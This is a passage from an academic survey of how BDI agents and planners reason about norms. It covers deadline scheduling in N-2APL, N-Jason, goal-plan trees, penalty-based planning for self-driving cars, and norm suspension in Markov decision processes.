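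Some plans, which N-2APL calls atomic, need the agent's undivided attention. A reviewer cannot read two papers at once, but it can eat a sandwich on the train while reading one. A set of plans is *feasible* if it meets three conditions:

- Every plan can finish by its deadline. In other words, its next start time plus its remaining duration is no later than the deadline.
- No two atomic plans overlap.
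- No other plan interrupts an atomic plan that is already running.

Usually several sets are feasible, and the agent commits to one that is *preference-maximal*, meaning that the agent has a good reason for each plan it leaves out. The plan may be impossible to finish on time even by itself, clash with plans in the set that matter at least as much, or violate a prohibition that matters at least as much.

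The scheduling algorithm finds such a set as follows:

1. Take the plans in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. If a plan would violate a prohibition with a higher priority than its own, drop it.
3. If the plan is not atomic, keep it if it can finish on time, and start it now.
4. If the plan is atomic, insert it among the atomic plans already kept, in order of deadline. Keep it if they can all still finish on time, and otherwise drop it.

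In this example, a reviewer has a family emergency and two papers to review, and each of the three needs the reviewer's full attention. Times are in hours from now.

| Plan | Priority | Takes | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | Highest | 4 | 5 | Runs from 0 to 4 |
| Review for a major conference | Middle | 3 | 8 | Runs from 4 to 7 |
| Review for a workshop | Lowest | 3 | 9 | Would end at 10, so the agent drops it |

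The agent gives up the workshop review immediately and accepts the sanction, perhaps a place on the organisers' blacklist. It does not use the two free hours before the deadline to start a review it can't finish. The agent chooses which plan to drop by priority and orders the rest by deadline. If the workshop mattered more than the conference, the agent would drop the conference review instead.

The agent weighs bans in the same way. Suppose its only plan for the conference review involves showing the paper to a student, which the conference forbids. If the agent considers the penalty for this worse than the penalty for a missing review, it drops the plan. Otherwise it shows the paper to the student and accepts the penalty. The algorithm is stricter here than the definition of a preference-maximal set, which allows but does not require the agent to leave out a plan that breaks a serious ban.

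An agent can drop a running atomic plan but cannot pause it. If the emergency arises an hour into the conference review, finishing the review would delay the agent's response too long, so the agent drops the review. It keeps the goal and can start the review over after the emergency, but it loses the hour of work.

N-2APL also treats every deadline as final. Once the agent can no longer meet an obligation's deadline, it stops trying, because it will incur the sanction anyway. The design therefore suits only obligations that lapse at their deadline.

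The algorithm as printed also has a bug. To insert a plan ahead of others, it gives the others later start times, but it does not restore their old times if it then rejects the new plan. Suppose the workshop review were due at hour 3. The algorithm would try to put the review first, move the emergency to hour 3, find that the emergency would end at hour 7, and drop the review. The emergency would keep its new start time and miss its deadline. A programmer can fix this by saving the old start times before each attempt.

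### Why N-2APL does not look for the best schedule

Alechina and colleagues call an agent "perfectly norm-aware rational" if it always commits to the best feasible set of plans. If priorities are numbers, the best set is the one with the highest total priority. They prove that no such agent can have a tractable deliberation procedure, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of plans. They assume, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no such procedure.

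The difficulty arises even if every plan has the same deadline. The agent then has to choose the most valuable set of plans that fits into a fixed number of hours. This is the knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable selection of items. It is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

N-2APL's weaker standard avoids this problem, and its algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans. The tradeoff is that, as in BOID, the agent doesn't add priorities together, so it would abandon ten workshop reviews to finish one conference review. It may also choose badly between plans of equal priority. Suppose three equally important reviews are due in six hours, and one takes five hours while the others take three hours each. The agent could finish the two short reviews, but if it considers the long one first, it keeps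 that one and drops the others. This choice is still preference-maximal, because the long review clashes with each of the short ones and is equally important.

Alechina and colleagues prove that relaxing any of several other restrictions in N-2APL makes deliberation intractable or makes the agent fail to meet even the weaker standard.

| Relaxation | Why scheduling becomes harder |
|---|---|
| A prohibition can end at a set time | A plan may have to wait for the ban to end, so it has an earliest start as well as a deadline |
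| A plan can contain atomic steps | Each atomic step has to wait for the steps before it |
| An atomic plan excludes all other plans, as in 2APL | The scheduler has to arrange the other plans in groups around the atomic ones |
| Actions in the outside world cannot run in parallel | How long a plan takes depends on which other plans are running |

With the second and fourth relaxations, the programmer has to choose whether the agent takes the exact timing of every step or action into account. Doing so makes scheduling intractable, but without this information the agent risks committing to plans that it later has to abandon, even though its goals and norms have not changed.

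These results concern the worst case as the number of plans grows, but many agents have few plans to schedule. Ten competing plans give 1,024 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly, so a designer could sum priorities and find the best set by brute force. With 40 plans there are about a trillion sets, and N-2APL's restrictions become worthwhile.

### Norms the programmer did not foresee

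N-Jason adds N-2APL's style of scheduling to Jason and lets an agent act on norms for which it has no specific plan. In *N-Jason*, Lee and colleagues extend Jason's notation so that goals can have deadlines and priorities, and plans can have durations. The agent receives obligations in the form obl(act, deadline, violation). Two of N-Jason's designers, Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, also helped design N-2APL.

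Suppose the passenger agent arrives in a new city and receives the norm obl(stamp_ticket, 900, fine). Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, describe how the agent responds:

1. It looks for a plan that responds to this obligation, and finds none.
2. It takes the required act out of the norm and looks for any plan that responds to "stamp_ticket". If it finds one, it adds the obligation to its events. Lee and colleagues call this event reconsideration.
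3. It selects a plan whose context condition holds, a step they call option reconsideration.
4. It schedules the plan by deadline and priority. The priority comes from the "violation" part of the norm, where a higher value indicates a more serious breach.

The agent can still break the norm, because the scheduler may drop the plan in favour of something more important. When an action and the ban against it have equal priority, an N-2APL agent performs the action, while an N-Jason agent obeys the ban.

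The method depends on the norm and the agent using the same name for the act. If the act is "validate_ticket" in the city's norm, the agent will not find its plan for "stamp_ticket". The method also handles only norms about acts. Lee and colleagues leave norms about states, such as having a valid ticket, to future work. They also acknowledge that an agent's behaviour may surprise its programmer, who wrote the plan for a different purpose.

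### Turning norms into goals and plans

The extensions described so far all change the interpreter, the program that runs the agent's reasoning cycle. Winikoff and colleagues' method leaves the interpreter unchanged and expresses each norm using the goals and plans that every BDI language already has. It starts from a goal-plan tree, a diagram that shows the plans that could achieve each goal and the actions and subgoals in each plan. The method has four steps.

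**Translate the norm.** Each norm becomes a goal with three plans. For the ticket norm, they are:

| Plan | When it is available | What the agent does | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate | The agent is a passenger | Nothing | Anticipated fine, loss of reputation |
| Conform | The agent is a passenger | Buys a ticket | Price of the ticket, which supports a public good |
| Not applicable | The agent is not a paying passenger | Nothing | None |

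When a norm bans an action, such as phoning on the train, the agent does nothing if it conforms and makes the call if it violates the norm. If the norm does not apply to the agent, it makes the call as usual.

The programmer links the norm to the agent's plans at the point where the norm becomes relevant and the agent can still comply. If passengers can buy tickets online at any time, the link can go at the start of the plan for taking the train. If the station sells tickets only from a machine, the link has to come after the agent arrives and before it boards. For a ban, the programmer replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action with a link to the norm's goal. In Jason, a link is one line of code that suspends the journey, deals with the norm and then resumes it.

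Winikoff and colleagues add valuings, an idea they take from earlier work on value-based plan selection. A valuing is a property that counts for or against an option, such as "fast", "sustainable" or "medium cost". A plan linked to a norm also receives that norm's valuings, so the agent considers the ticket or the fine when it chooses between the train and the car.

**State preferences.** The programmer writes rules for when the agent prefers one set of valuings to another. These preferences must not be circular, but they don't have to rank every pair of options. An option is "best" if the agent prefers no other available option to it. The programmer adds this test to the plans' context conditions, and Jason's normal selection procedure then chooses among the plans whose conditions hold.

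In the commuting example, the agent prefers faster options and uses cost to break ties. Driving and ride-sharing are fast, the train is medium and walking is slow. If the agent values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so the train ranks equal to driving on speed. The costs are 3 for a shared ride, 2 for driving, 1 for a train ticket and 1.5 for the anticipated fine, which already accounts for the chance of getting caught. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it feels about paying for public services.

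| Agent's situation | Factor | Ticket counts as | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not value sustainability, has a car | – | – | Drive |
| Does not value sustainability, has no car | – | – | Share a ride |
| Values sustainability, has no car | 0.5 | 0.5 | Train with a ticket |
| Values sustainability, has no car | 2 | 2 | Train without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, has a car that costs less to use than the ticket | 1 | 1 | Drive |

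The last three rows correspond to the three abilities that Winikoff and colleagues require of a norm-aware agent: adding a step to its plan, knowingly violating the norm, and changing its plan because of the norm. In the last row, an agent unaware of the norm would have taken the train because it seemed free.

The decision about the ticket resembles the expected-cost rule of the previous section. The agent violates the norm when the adjusted price of the ticket exceeds the anticipated fine, that is, when the factor is above 1.5. Although valuings can be qualitative, this decision depends on numbers. Loss of reputation is one consequence of a violation, but it doesn't affect the choice because the agent's preference rules cover only speed, sustainability and cost.

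The method makes norms easy to change. To exempt children under five at all times and people aged 65 and over outside peak hours, the programmer only has to redefine "passenger". A norm about reduced fares needs a new goal with four plans, because a passenger can violate it either by travelling without a ticket or by using a reduced-fare ticket without carrying proof of entitlement.

An agent can also reconsider a norm when a plan fails. In one variation, a norm limits working from home to three days a week. An agent that has used up its three days sets out for the office to avoid a violation. If the journey fails and the agent is about to be late for a meeting, it works from home, because it gives being on time a higher priority than the norm.

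### Comparing the designs

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier designs by asking whether each has the three abilities and works with an unmodified BDI language. The comparison includes social commitments, which are promises between agents that usually carry no sanctions.

| Design | Adds steps to comply | Can violate knowingly | Norms affect the choice of plan | Works with an unmodified language |
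|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck | No | No | Only by suppressing plans | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-plan trees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Meneguzzi and Luck's agents and N-2APL agents both respond to an obligation by trying to fulfil it, so either could buy a ticket. They presumably get a "no" in the first column because they do not insert the purchase into the plan for taking the train. N-2APL rejects plans that break serious bans, which is one way norms can affect the choice of plan. JaCaMo gets a "yes" for violation, although it does not help the agent decide whether to break a norm.

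The table also leaves out the advantages of the other designs. The goal-plan-tree method has no scheduler, so it gives the reviewer no way to choose which paper to give up. N-2APL or N-Jason would be better for agents that face many deadlines, and ν-BDI would be better for controlling the exact values in a plan. Goal-plan trees suit a programmer who already has a working BDI agent and knows which norms the agent will face.

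Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The programmer has to find the right places for the links by hand. A tool could find them if it knew the effects of every action, but supplying this information might be more work than it saves. The method also has trouble with bans on states, such as being on a train without a ticket, because an ordinary BDI agent cannot look ahead to see whether a plan will lead to the forbidden state. The programmer can instead ban boarding without a ticket, but that ban does not cover a passenger who boards with a valid ticket and stays on after it expires.

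So far, Winikoff and colleagues have applied the method only to the commuting example and its variations. They plan to build a larger system, which would also let them measure how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down. Their agent cannot yet take on a new norm while running, because this would mean adding plans to its library. N-Jason agents can accept a new norm at run time, but only if they already have a plan for the required act.

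## How does an agent plan when some plans break norms?

Most of the agents in the previous section choose from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. ν-BDI, for example, compares every way of carrying out a stored plan, but if every way breaks a norm, it cannot devise a new plan. A planner can, because it starts from a description of the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. It can insert an action such as buying a ticket wherever the journey allows, while in the goal-plan-tree method the programmer has to find that place by hand.

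In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) distinguish three ways an agent can take norms into account: choosing a stored plan that complies, customising a stored plan, and generating a new one. The designs below customise or generate plans, and all of them can return a plan that breaks a norm.

### The planning problem

Shams and colleagues define a normative planning problem by the facts that can be true or false, the initial state, the actions, the goals and the norms. Each action has preconditions, effects and a duration, and each goal has a value. Each norm has a triggering action, a required or forbidden action, a deadline and a cost for violating it. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out and that achieves at least one goal. The best plan has the highest utility:

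utility = total value of the goals it achieves − total cost of the norm instances it violates

In their example, an agent advises a team after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids the team from starting to build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, and breaking it carries a penalty of 5. Another requires the team to stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10.

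| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch medicine but build no shelter | Hospital | None | 25 |
| Check for shocks again just before building | Hospital and camp | Shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Check for shocks only at the start | Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The third plan beats the second only because the team stops checking for shocks. The ban begins when the team detects a shock, so an agent that maximises utility can avoid the ban by not checking. A ban that depended on the shocks themselves would prevent this, but norms in this model can refer only to actions.

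The printed action definitions would also rule out both camp plans. The team must detect a shock before it can evacuate the area, but it cannot build a shelter after detecting one, and no action removes the record of the detection. The utilities in the table hold only if the team can build a shelter after detecting a shock.

### Putting norms inside the planner

Panagiotidi makes norms part of the search for a plan. The method has four steps:

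1. Express each norm in temporal logic, with the conditions that activate, violate, end and repair it.
2. Turn these conditions into rules for the planner. For each action it considers, the planner can then work out which norm instances would become active or violated.
3. Give actions and violations costs that reflect the agent's preferences.
4. Search for the sequence of actions that best achieves the agent's objectives at these costs.

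Panagiotidi implemented norm-aware planning in two ways. The first uses TLPLAN, a planner that accepts temporal conditions on the whole course of a plan. The second includes the norms in the description of the planning problem, written in the standard language PDDL, along with separate repair norms. If a plan involves crossing a red light, for example, the planner can add paying the fine as a later step. Panagiotidi connected this version to the agent language 2APL and used a pizza delivery driver subject to traffic laws as the test case.

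The design also changes the BDI cycle. Many earlier designs check candidate plans for violations before the agent commits to one. Panagiotidi objects that this check repeats much of the search already done in planning. The new cycle drops the separate step of selecting intentions and passes the norms and all the agent's desires to the planner. The agent then follows the resulting plan until it is complete or no longer sound.

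In this design, norms affect how the agent pursues its objectives but don't change the objectives themselves. Suppose firefighters have to call reinforcements before entering a burning building. If the nearest station is far away, the planner can accept the penalty for breaking this rule and send the firefighters in at once. A duty unrelated to the agent's objectives affects the plan only through the penalty for ignoring it.

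Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, also express norms in terms of classical planning. They develop one representation for norms about actions in a given context and another, based on temporal logic, for norms about sequences of states.

### Customising a stored plan

In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues keep the plan library but let norms determine the details. They store each plan as a tree in which an AND node requires all the steps below it and an OR node requires one of them. For example, to build a refugee camp at location (X, Y), the agent gathers intelligence about the location, clears the area itself or hires someone to do it, and then builds the camp and its roads.

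The plan leaves X and Y open, and norms restrict their values. Under one norm, if the agent clears an area itself, it must choose a location with X ≤ 8 and Y = 2. Unlike most obligations in this field, this one does not require the agent to perform the action it governs. If the agent hired someone else to clear the area, the norm would not apply. A permission makes an exception to an obligation or prohibition. Carrying out an action can create new norms or cancel old ones.

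The search for the best way to carry out the plan works as follows:

1. Take the partial plan with the highest utility so far.
2. Find the norms that apply to its next action.
3. Try every subset of these norms as the ones to obey, and discard any subset that leaves no possible values for the variables.
4. For each remaining subset, add the rewards for complying and subtract the costs of the action and of the violations.
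5. Update the norms in force, add each possible next action from the tree, and repeat.

Each choice an agent makes affects the rest of its plan. For example, gathering intelligence about one location fixes X and Y for the rest of the plan, which may make a later norm impossible to obey. When searching for a plan, the agent can therefore accept a small violation early to avoid a larger one later.

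Oren and colleagues tested the method with an agent that clears bombs from a grid. The agent earns 10 points for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It loses 1 point for stepping onto a dangerous bomb's square and 100 for causing an explosion too close to itself. An agent that always complies will never move if dangerous bombs surround it. The norm-aware agent steps onto one of the squares and explodes the bomb on the opposite side from two squares away, scoring 9 points in total.

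As printed, the algorithm would miss this plan because it stops at the first complete plan it finds. It would return the plan of staying put and doing nothing, worth 0, before looking past the step that lowers the value by 1. The search has to continue after the first complete plan, as Oren and colleagues' description of it implies.

Across randomly generated grids, the norm-aware agent did only slightly better than the compliant one, because the two behave differently only when bombs trap the agent. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action. In the worst case, this time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because each extra norm doubles the subsets to try in step 3. Oren and colleagues suggest estimating the value of the rest of a plan, for example by assuming no more violations, and dropping partial plans that score far below the others.

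### Generating plans and defending the choice

Shams and colleagues generate plans with answer set programming. One rule of their program lets the agent start any action at any time. Other rules discard every answer set in which an action's preconditions fail while it is under way, two incompatible actions overlap, or the agent achieves no goal. Each remaining answer set is a plan. The program records which norms each plan violates, calculates each plan's utility and returns the best plan.

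The printed calculation adds up a set of values, and a set cannot contain the same value twice. Two goals worth 18 each would therefore count as 18 in total. The problem does not arise in the earthquake example because its goals have different values.

This method needs a number for every goal and norm. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues replace the numbers with arguments. There is an argument for carrying out each plan, for achieving each feasible goal and for obeying each norm that the plan activates. An argument for a goal attacks any plan that fails to achieve it, and an argument for a norm attacks any plan that violates it. Arguments for incompatible goals and norms attack each other, unless the agent ranks one of them higher. A plan is *justified* if it belongs to a consistent set of arguments that defeats all its attackers.

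In one example, an employee wants to submit a report, obtain a certificate and go on strike, but cannot both strike and submit the report. Accepting company funding creates a duty to attend a meeting, and taking a test creates a duty to attend an interview. When the meeting and the interview clash, the employee ranks the interview higher.

| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
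| A | Report | None | No |
| B | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting | Yes |
| C | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting, stay out of the office during leave | Yes |
| D | Strike, certificate | Attend the meeting | Yes |

Plan A breaks no norm, but it gives up the certificate for no reason. The other plans miss the meeting, but this objection is answered because the interview is more important. If the agent lacks a full ranking of its goals and norms, it compares the justified plans by the number of goals they achieve and then by the number of norms they violate. Plans B and D tie for best. The agent can also use the arguments in a dialogue to explain its choice.

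Under this method, an agent cannot break a norm unless a conflicting goal or norm justifies the violation. But the method compares justified plans by their goals first and their violations second, so one extra goal outweighs any number of violations. Its definition of conflict is also too broad. It treats a goal that requires a shelter as incompatible with any temporary ban on building one, and it excludes plans that satisfy both, including the best plan in the earthquake example, in which the team builds the shelter after the ban ends. The 2017 paper avoids this by inferring conflicts from the plans themselves. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, extends the argument-based approach to goals that an agent must maintain.

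### Adding penalties to a policy

Tummala and Inclezan also generate plans with answer set programming. They write the norms in AOPL-P, which adds penalties to the policy language AOPL. Every rule has a label, so the program can report which rules a plan breaks and what each violation costs. One of their traffic rules, with its penalty, is:

- r6(L): obl(stop(L)) **if** pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
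- penalty(r6(L), 3)

The penalty can depend on how serious the violation is. Where the speed limit is below 55 mph, the policy does not permit the agent to exceed it by more than 5 mph. A violation carries a penalty of 1 point if the agent is less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more. The agent can violate strict rules as well as defeasible ones.

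At each step of a plan, the agent incurs a penalty in three cases:

1. The plan includes an action that the policy does not permit, such as speeding.
2. The plan omits an action that the policy requires, such as stopping for pedestrians.
3. The plan includes an action that the policy requires the agent to avoid, such as entering a street marked "Do not enter".

Harders and Inclezan's 2023 framework, on which this one builds, had three behaviour modes, or attitudes to compliance, but no penalties. *Safe* and *Normal* agents never choose a forbidden action. Safe agents prefer plans with a high share of explicitly permitted actions, and Normal agents prefer short plans. *Risky* agents take the shortest plan and ignore the policy, so they do not distinguish between driving down a no-entry street at the speed limit and doing so at 20 mph over it.

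Tummala and Inclezan replace these modes with two others. In non-emergency mode, the agent minimises the total penalty and breaks ties by time. In emergency mode, it minimises time and breaks ties by penalty. Driving between two neighbouring locations takes 5 time units above 55 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55 mph, and 15 units at lower speeds. A stop takes 2 units.

In their main example, a self-driving car travels from location 6 to location 10. A no-entry street lies on the direct route, and a school bus has stopped on the other. The emergency plan takes the direct route:

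| Drive | Speed | Limit | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 45 | 15 | 3 for speeding, 3 for the no-entry street | 10 |
| 8 to 7 | 85 | 45 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 | 45 | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 85 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **30** |

The non-emergency plan follows the longer route, with five drives and a stop for the bus. It takes 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 time units and incurs no penalty.

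The printed rules do not explain why the emergency plan includes any driving at 45 mph. Driving at 85 mph throughout would cut the time to 20 units for the same 15 points, so the program presumably has a speed cap on some streets that is missing from the description.

Neither mode weighs time against penalties. An emergency agent would accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save one unit of time, and a non-emergency agent would accept any delay to avoid one point. If the agent instead valued a unit of time at w points, it would take the fast route when 15 + 30w < 67w, that is, when w is above about 0.41. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a different compromise, in which the agent minimises the penalty among plans that meet a time limit.

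### Protecting pedestrians

A 3-point penalty for breaking the pedestrian rule would not protect anyone in an emergency. In one scenario, the car must drive from location 6 to location 4 while people are crossing at location 5. Driving through takes 15 units and stopping takes 17, so an emergency agent would drive through.

Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalties for endangering pedestrians or passing a stopped school bus to 50, mark them as "high", and add a hard constraint that rejects any plan with a high penalty. The solver applies this constraint before it compares times and penalties, so the constraint works the same way in both modes. The emergency plan now drives to location 5 at 85 mph, stops, and continues at 45 mph. The 2023 framework's Risky agent drives straight through the crossing. Its plan has fewer steps but takes 20 time units, because the agent ignores how long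 each step takes and drives the second stretch at 15 mph.

The constraint prevents only the harms that the high-penalty rules describe. Approaching a crossing at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone is dangerous too, but it counts as ordinary speeding under the policy. If every possible plan harms someone, the constraint also leaves the agent with no plan. Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the constraint in such cases with a top-priority instruction to minimise high penalties.

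### Speed and plan quality

Tummala and Inclezan compared their framework with the 2023 one in two settings. In the Rooms domain, an agent crosses a building with locked doors, fires and contaminated rooms. In the Traffic domain, it drives through a small town with fourteen locations. They ran each scenario ten times.

| Setting | Scenarios | With penalties | 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 14 | 0.15 to 0.42 seconds | 2.3 to 3.4 seconds |
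| Traffic | 13 | 3.6 to 18.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.8 seconds |

In the Rooms domain, the two frameworks found plans of the same length in every scenario. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the new framework's speed to its simpler measures, since the old one calculates the percentage of permitted actions in each plan.

In the Traffic domain, the new framework takes longer to plan than the 2023 framework because it also optimises the speed of every drive. A route of six drives has 46,656 combinations of speeds if there are six possible speeds, and about 1.8 million if there are eleven. The extra computation produces better plans. The 2023 framework's Normal agent sometimes drives at 5 mph where the limit is 25, which could provoke other drivers into taking risks, while the new agent stays close to the limit.

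A later version ignores rules about actions that the agent cannot physically perform at that step. This reduced the times in the Traffic domain to between 2.6 and 6.0 seconds, with the largest savings in the slowest scenarios. The change also corrects a fault in rule r6, which as printed requires the car to stop at any location where pedestrians are crossing, even one far from the car.

These times are acceptable for planning a route in advance, but a car that has to replan when a pedestrian steps into the road cannot wait several seconds. The tests also used a small map and a policy of eleven rules, so they do not show how the method would perform with a real traffic code.

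### Who sets the penalties?

Tummala and Inclezan assume that experts in the domain and in ethics will set the penalties. Their scale from 1 to 3 is only an illustration, which they plan to refine with ethicists. The numbers represent how serious a violation is rather than the punishment the agent expects, because the planner counts every violation whether or not anyone would detect it.

Adding the penalty points assumes that violations are independent and that their seriousness is comparable. Three minor speeding offences then count as much as running a red light, which carries 3 points. The scale also stops at 3, so driving at 85 mph in a 15 mph zone carries no more points than driving at 35 mph there.

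The total penalty also depends on how the designer divides up the rules and the map. If two rules forbid the same act, the agent gets two penalties. If the map has an extra junction halfway along a street, speeding down that street takes two steps and adds 6 points instead of 3. A designer could reduce this distortion by basing the penalty on the distance or time spent speeding. Summing penalties still improves on the 2023 framework, which treated an action that broke two rules as a single violation.

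## What changes when outcomes are uncertain or behaviour is learned?

The planners in the previous section are given the state of the world and the outcome of each action. For a robot, both are usually uncertain, because sensors make errors and actions can fail. Waldner and colleagues' robot arm, for example, broke its rules mostly because it had the wrong position for the cube.

### Norms that apply to a degree

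Suppose a norm requires firefighters to abandon a rescue that becomes too risky, and an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its current rescue is too risky. If its beliefs are all-or-nothing, it must conclude either that the rescue is too risky and the duty applies in full, or that the rescue is safe and there is no duty. A slightly different sensor reading can reverse that conclusion.

Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, avoid this by giving every belief, desire and norm in their n-BDI architecture a degree from 0 to 1. Their fireman agent decides whether to obey the norm in four steps:

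1. **Salience.** Three experts rate the norm's importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, which produces 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58.
2. **Relevance.** It multiplies the salience by its certainty that the rescue is risky (0.5) and that it is acting as a fireman (1). The result is 0.32.
3. **Willingness.** It compares the consequences of complying with those of violating. For each option, it multiplies the probability of every consequence by how much it wants that consequence, and divides the total by the sum of the probabilities.
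4. **Strength of the goal.** It multiplies relevance by willingness.

In the example, the fireman has a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays. It wants each outcome fully. The choice to leave or stay is certain but has no value in itself, so it adds 1 to each option's sum of probabilities and nothing to its total value.

Leaving therefore scores 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 and staying scores 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. The fireman's willingness to leave is the difference, 0.13.

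This is above the example's threshold of 0.05, so the fireman forms a goal to leave, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04. If the fireman later becomes 20% certain that the fire is out, the norm's relevance falls by 0.20, from 0.32 to 0.12.

The fireman then gives up the rescue, although its intention to continue had a degree of 1. The example does not explain why such a weak goal should prevail. The calculation also leaves out the fireman's chance of surviving if it stays. If that were 50% too, willingness would fall to about −0.10 and the fireman would continue. The formula can account for this chance only if the designer supplies the missing belief.

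Criado and colleagues tested the architecture in a simulated building where a new fire started at every step. They compared a fireman using it with one that ignored the norm and one that left whenever more than 31% of the neighbouring cells were burning, the limit that had worked best in trials. The figures for victims are relative to the average number saved by a fireman that never gives up.

| Fireman | Victims saved | Fireman survives | Combined success |
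|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 100.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed risk limit | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| n-BDI, values all lives equally | 87.8% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| n-BDI, values its own life more | 84.2% | 79.8% | 66.2% |
| n-BDI, values victims' lives more | 99.9% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

The best n-BDI fireman beat the fixed-limit fireman by less than four points. Even this gain may not come from graded reasoning, because the n-BDI firemen also used their distance from the door and from visible victims, while the fixed-limit fireman looked only at the flames.

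### When a sanction changes what comes next

n-BDI weighs the immediate consequences of one decision. A Markov decision process represents a whole series of decisions. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Designers often discount the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is between 0 and 1.

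*Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, includes reactions to violations in the agent's decision process. A sanction can lower the agent's reward and can also change its later options, and the agent considers both effects when deciding whether to violate a norm. Fagundes, Ossowski, Cerquides and Noriega (2016) describe a normative Markov decision process, which lists the norms explicitly and includes the probability that the enforcer detects a violation. Norms can attach penalties to states or restrict which states an agent can reach.

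Taking future options into account can reverse the earlier fare dodger's decision. With a ticket price of 3, a fine of 60 and inspections on 4% of trips, the expected loss from dodging was 2.4, less than the price of a ticket. If a passenger who is caught also loses future travel worth L, the expected loss rises to 0.04 × (60 + L), which exceeds the ticket price once L is more than 15.

Suppose the operator bans offenders, who must then share a ride for 5 a day, which is 2 more than a ticket. The passenger buys a ticket if the ban would last eight days, at an extra cost of 16, but rides free if it would last seven, at an extra cost of 14. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, the eight-day ban counts as only about 10, so the passenger rides free again.

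The passenger may not know the inspection rate. In *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, by Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, agents learn from experience how closely an authority monitors each norm.

### Suspending norms at a cost

Fagundes and colleagues' self-interested agent treats norms as sources of penalties. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses the same kind of process for a robot that tries to obey its norms but cannot always obey them all. When complete compliance is impossible, the robot cannot choose a policy by maximising the probability of complete compliance, because that probability is zero for every policy.

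Their robot therefore decides at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. Each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a weight, and suspending it for a step incurs a penalty equal to that weight. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, where a penalty at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. In the main example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms and γ is 0.99.

| Norm | Weight |
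|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them get injured | 40,000 |

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the robot in four situations:

- **Ordinary cleaning.** A person keeps making messes and the battery runs down, so the rooms cannot always be clean. The robot suspends its duty now and then to recharge, because a flat battery would suspend it forever.
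- **A puddle.** Vacuuming it would damage the robot, at a cost of 200. The puddle evaporates in three steps, so waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if necessary.
- **Broken glass.** The person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the glass at each step. Leaving it for one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.
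- **Broken glass and a phone call.** The robot can now warn the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. The interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and never removing the glass costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass there.

The last result depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With the same norms but a γ of 0.996, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 250, and the robot would damage itself to remove it. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

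Their method also becomes slow with many norms, because each norm can be kept or suspended, which doubles the number of versions of every ordinary action. With twenty norms, each action has more than a million versions. The robot must also know all the transition probabilities in advance. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies a probabilistic deontic logic to learning agents, but does not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

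### A supervisor for a learning agent

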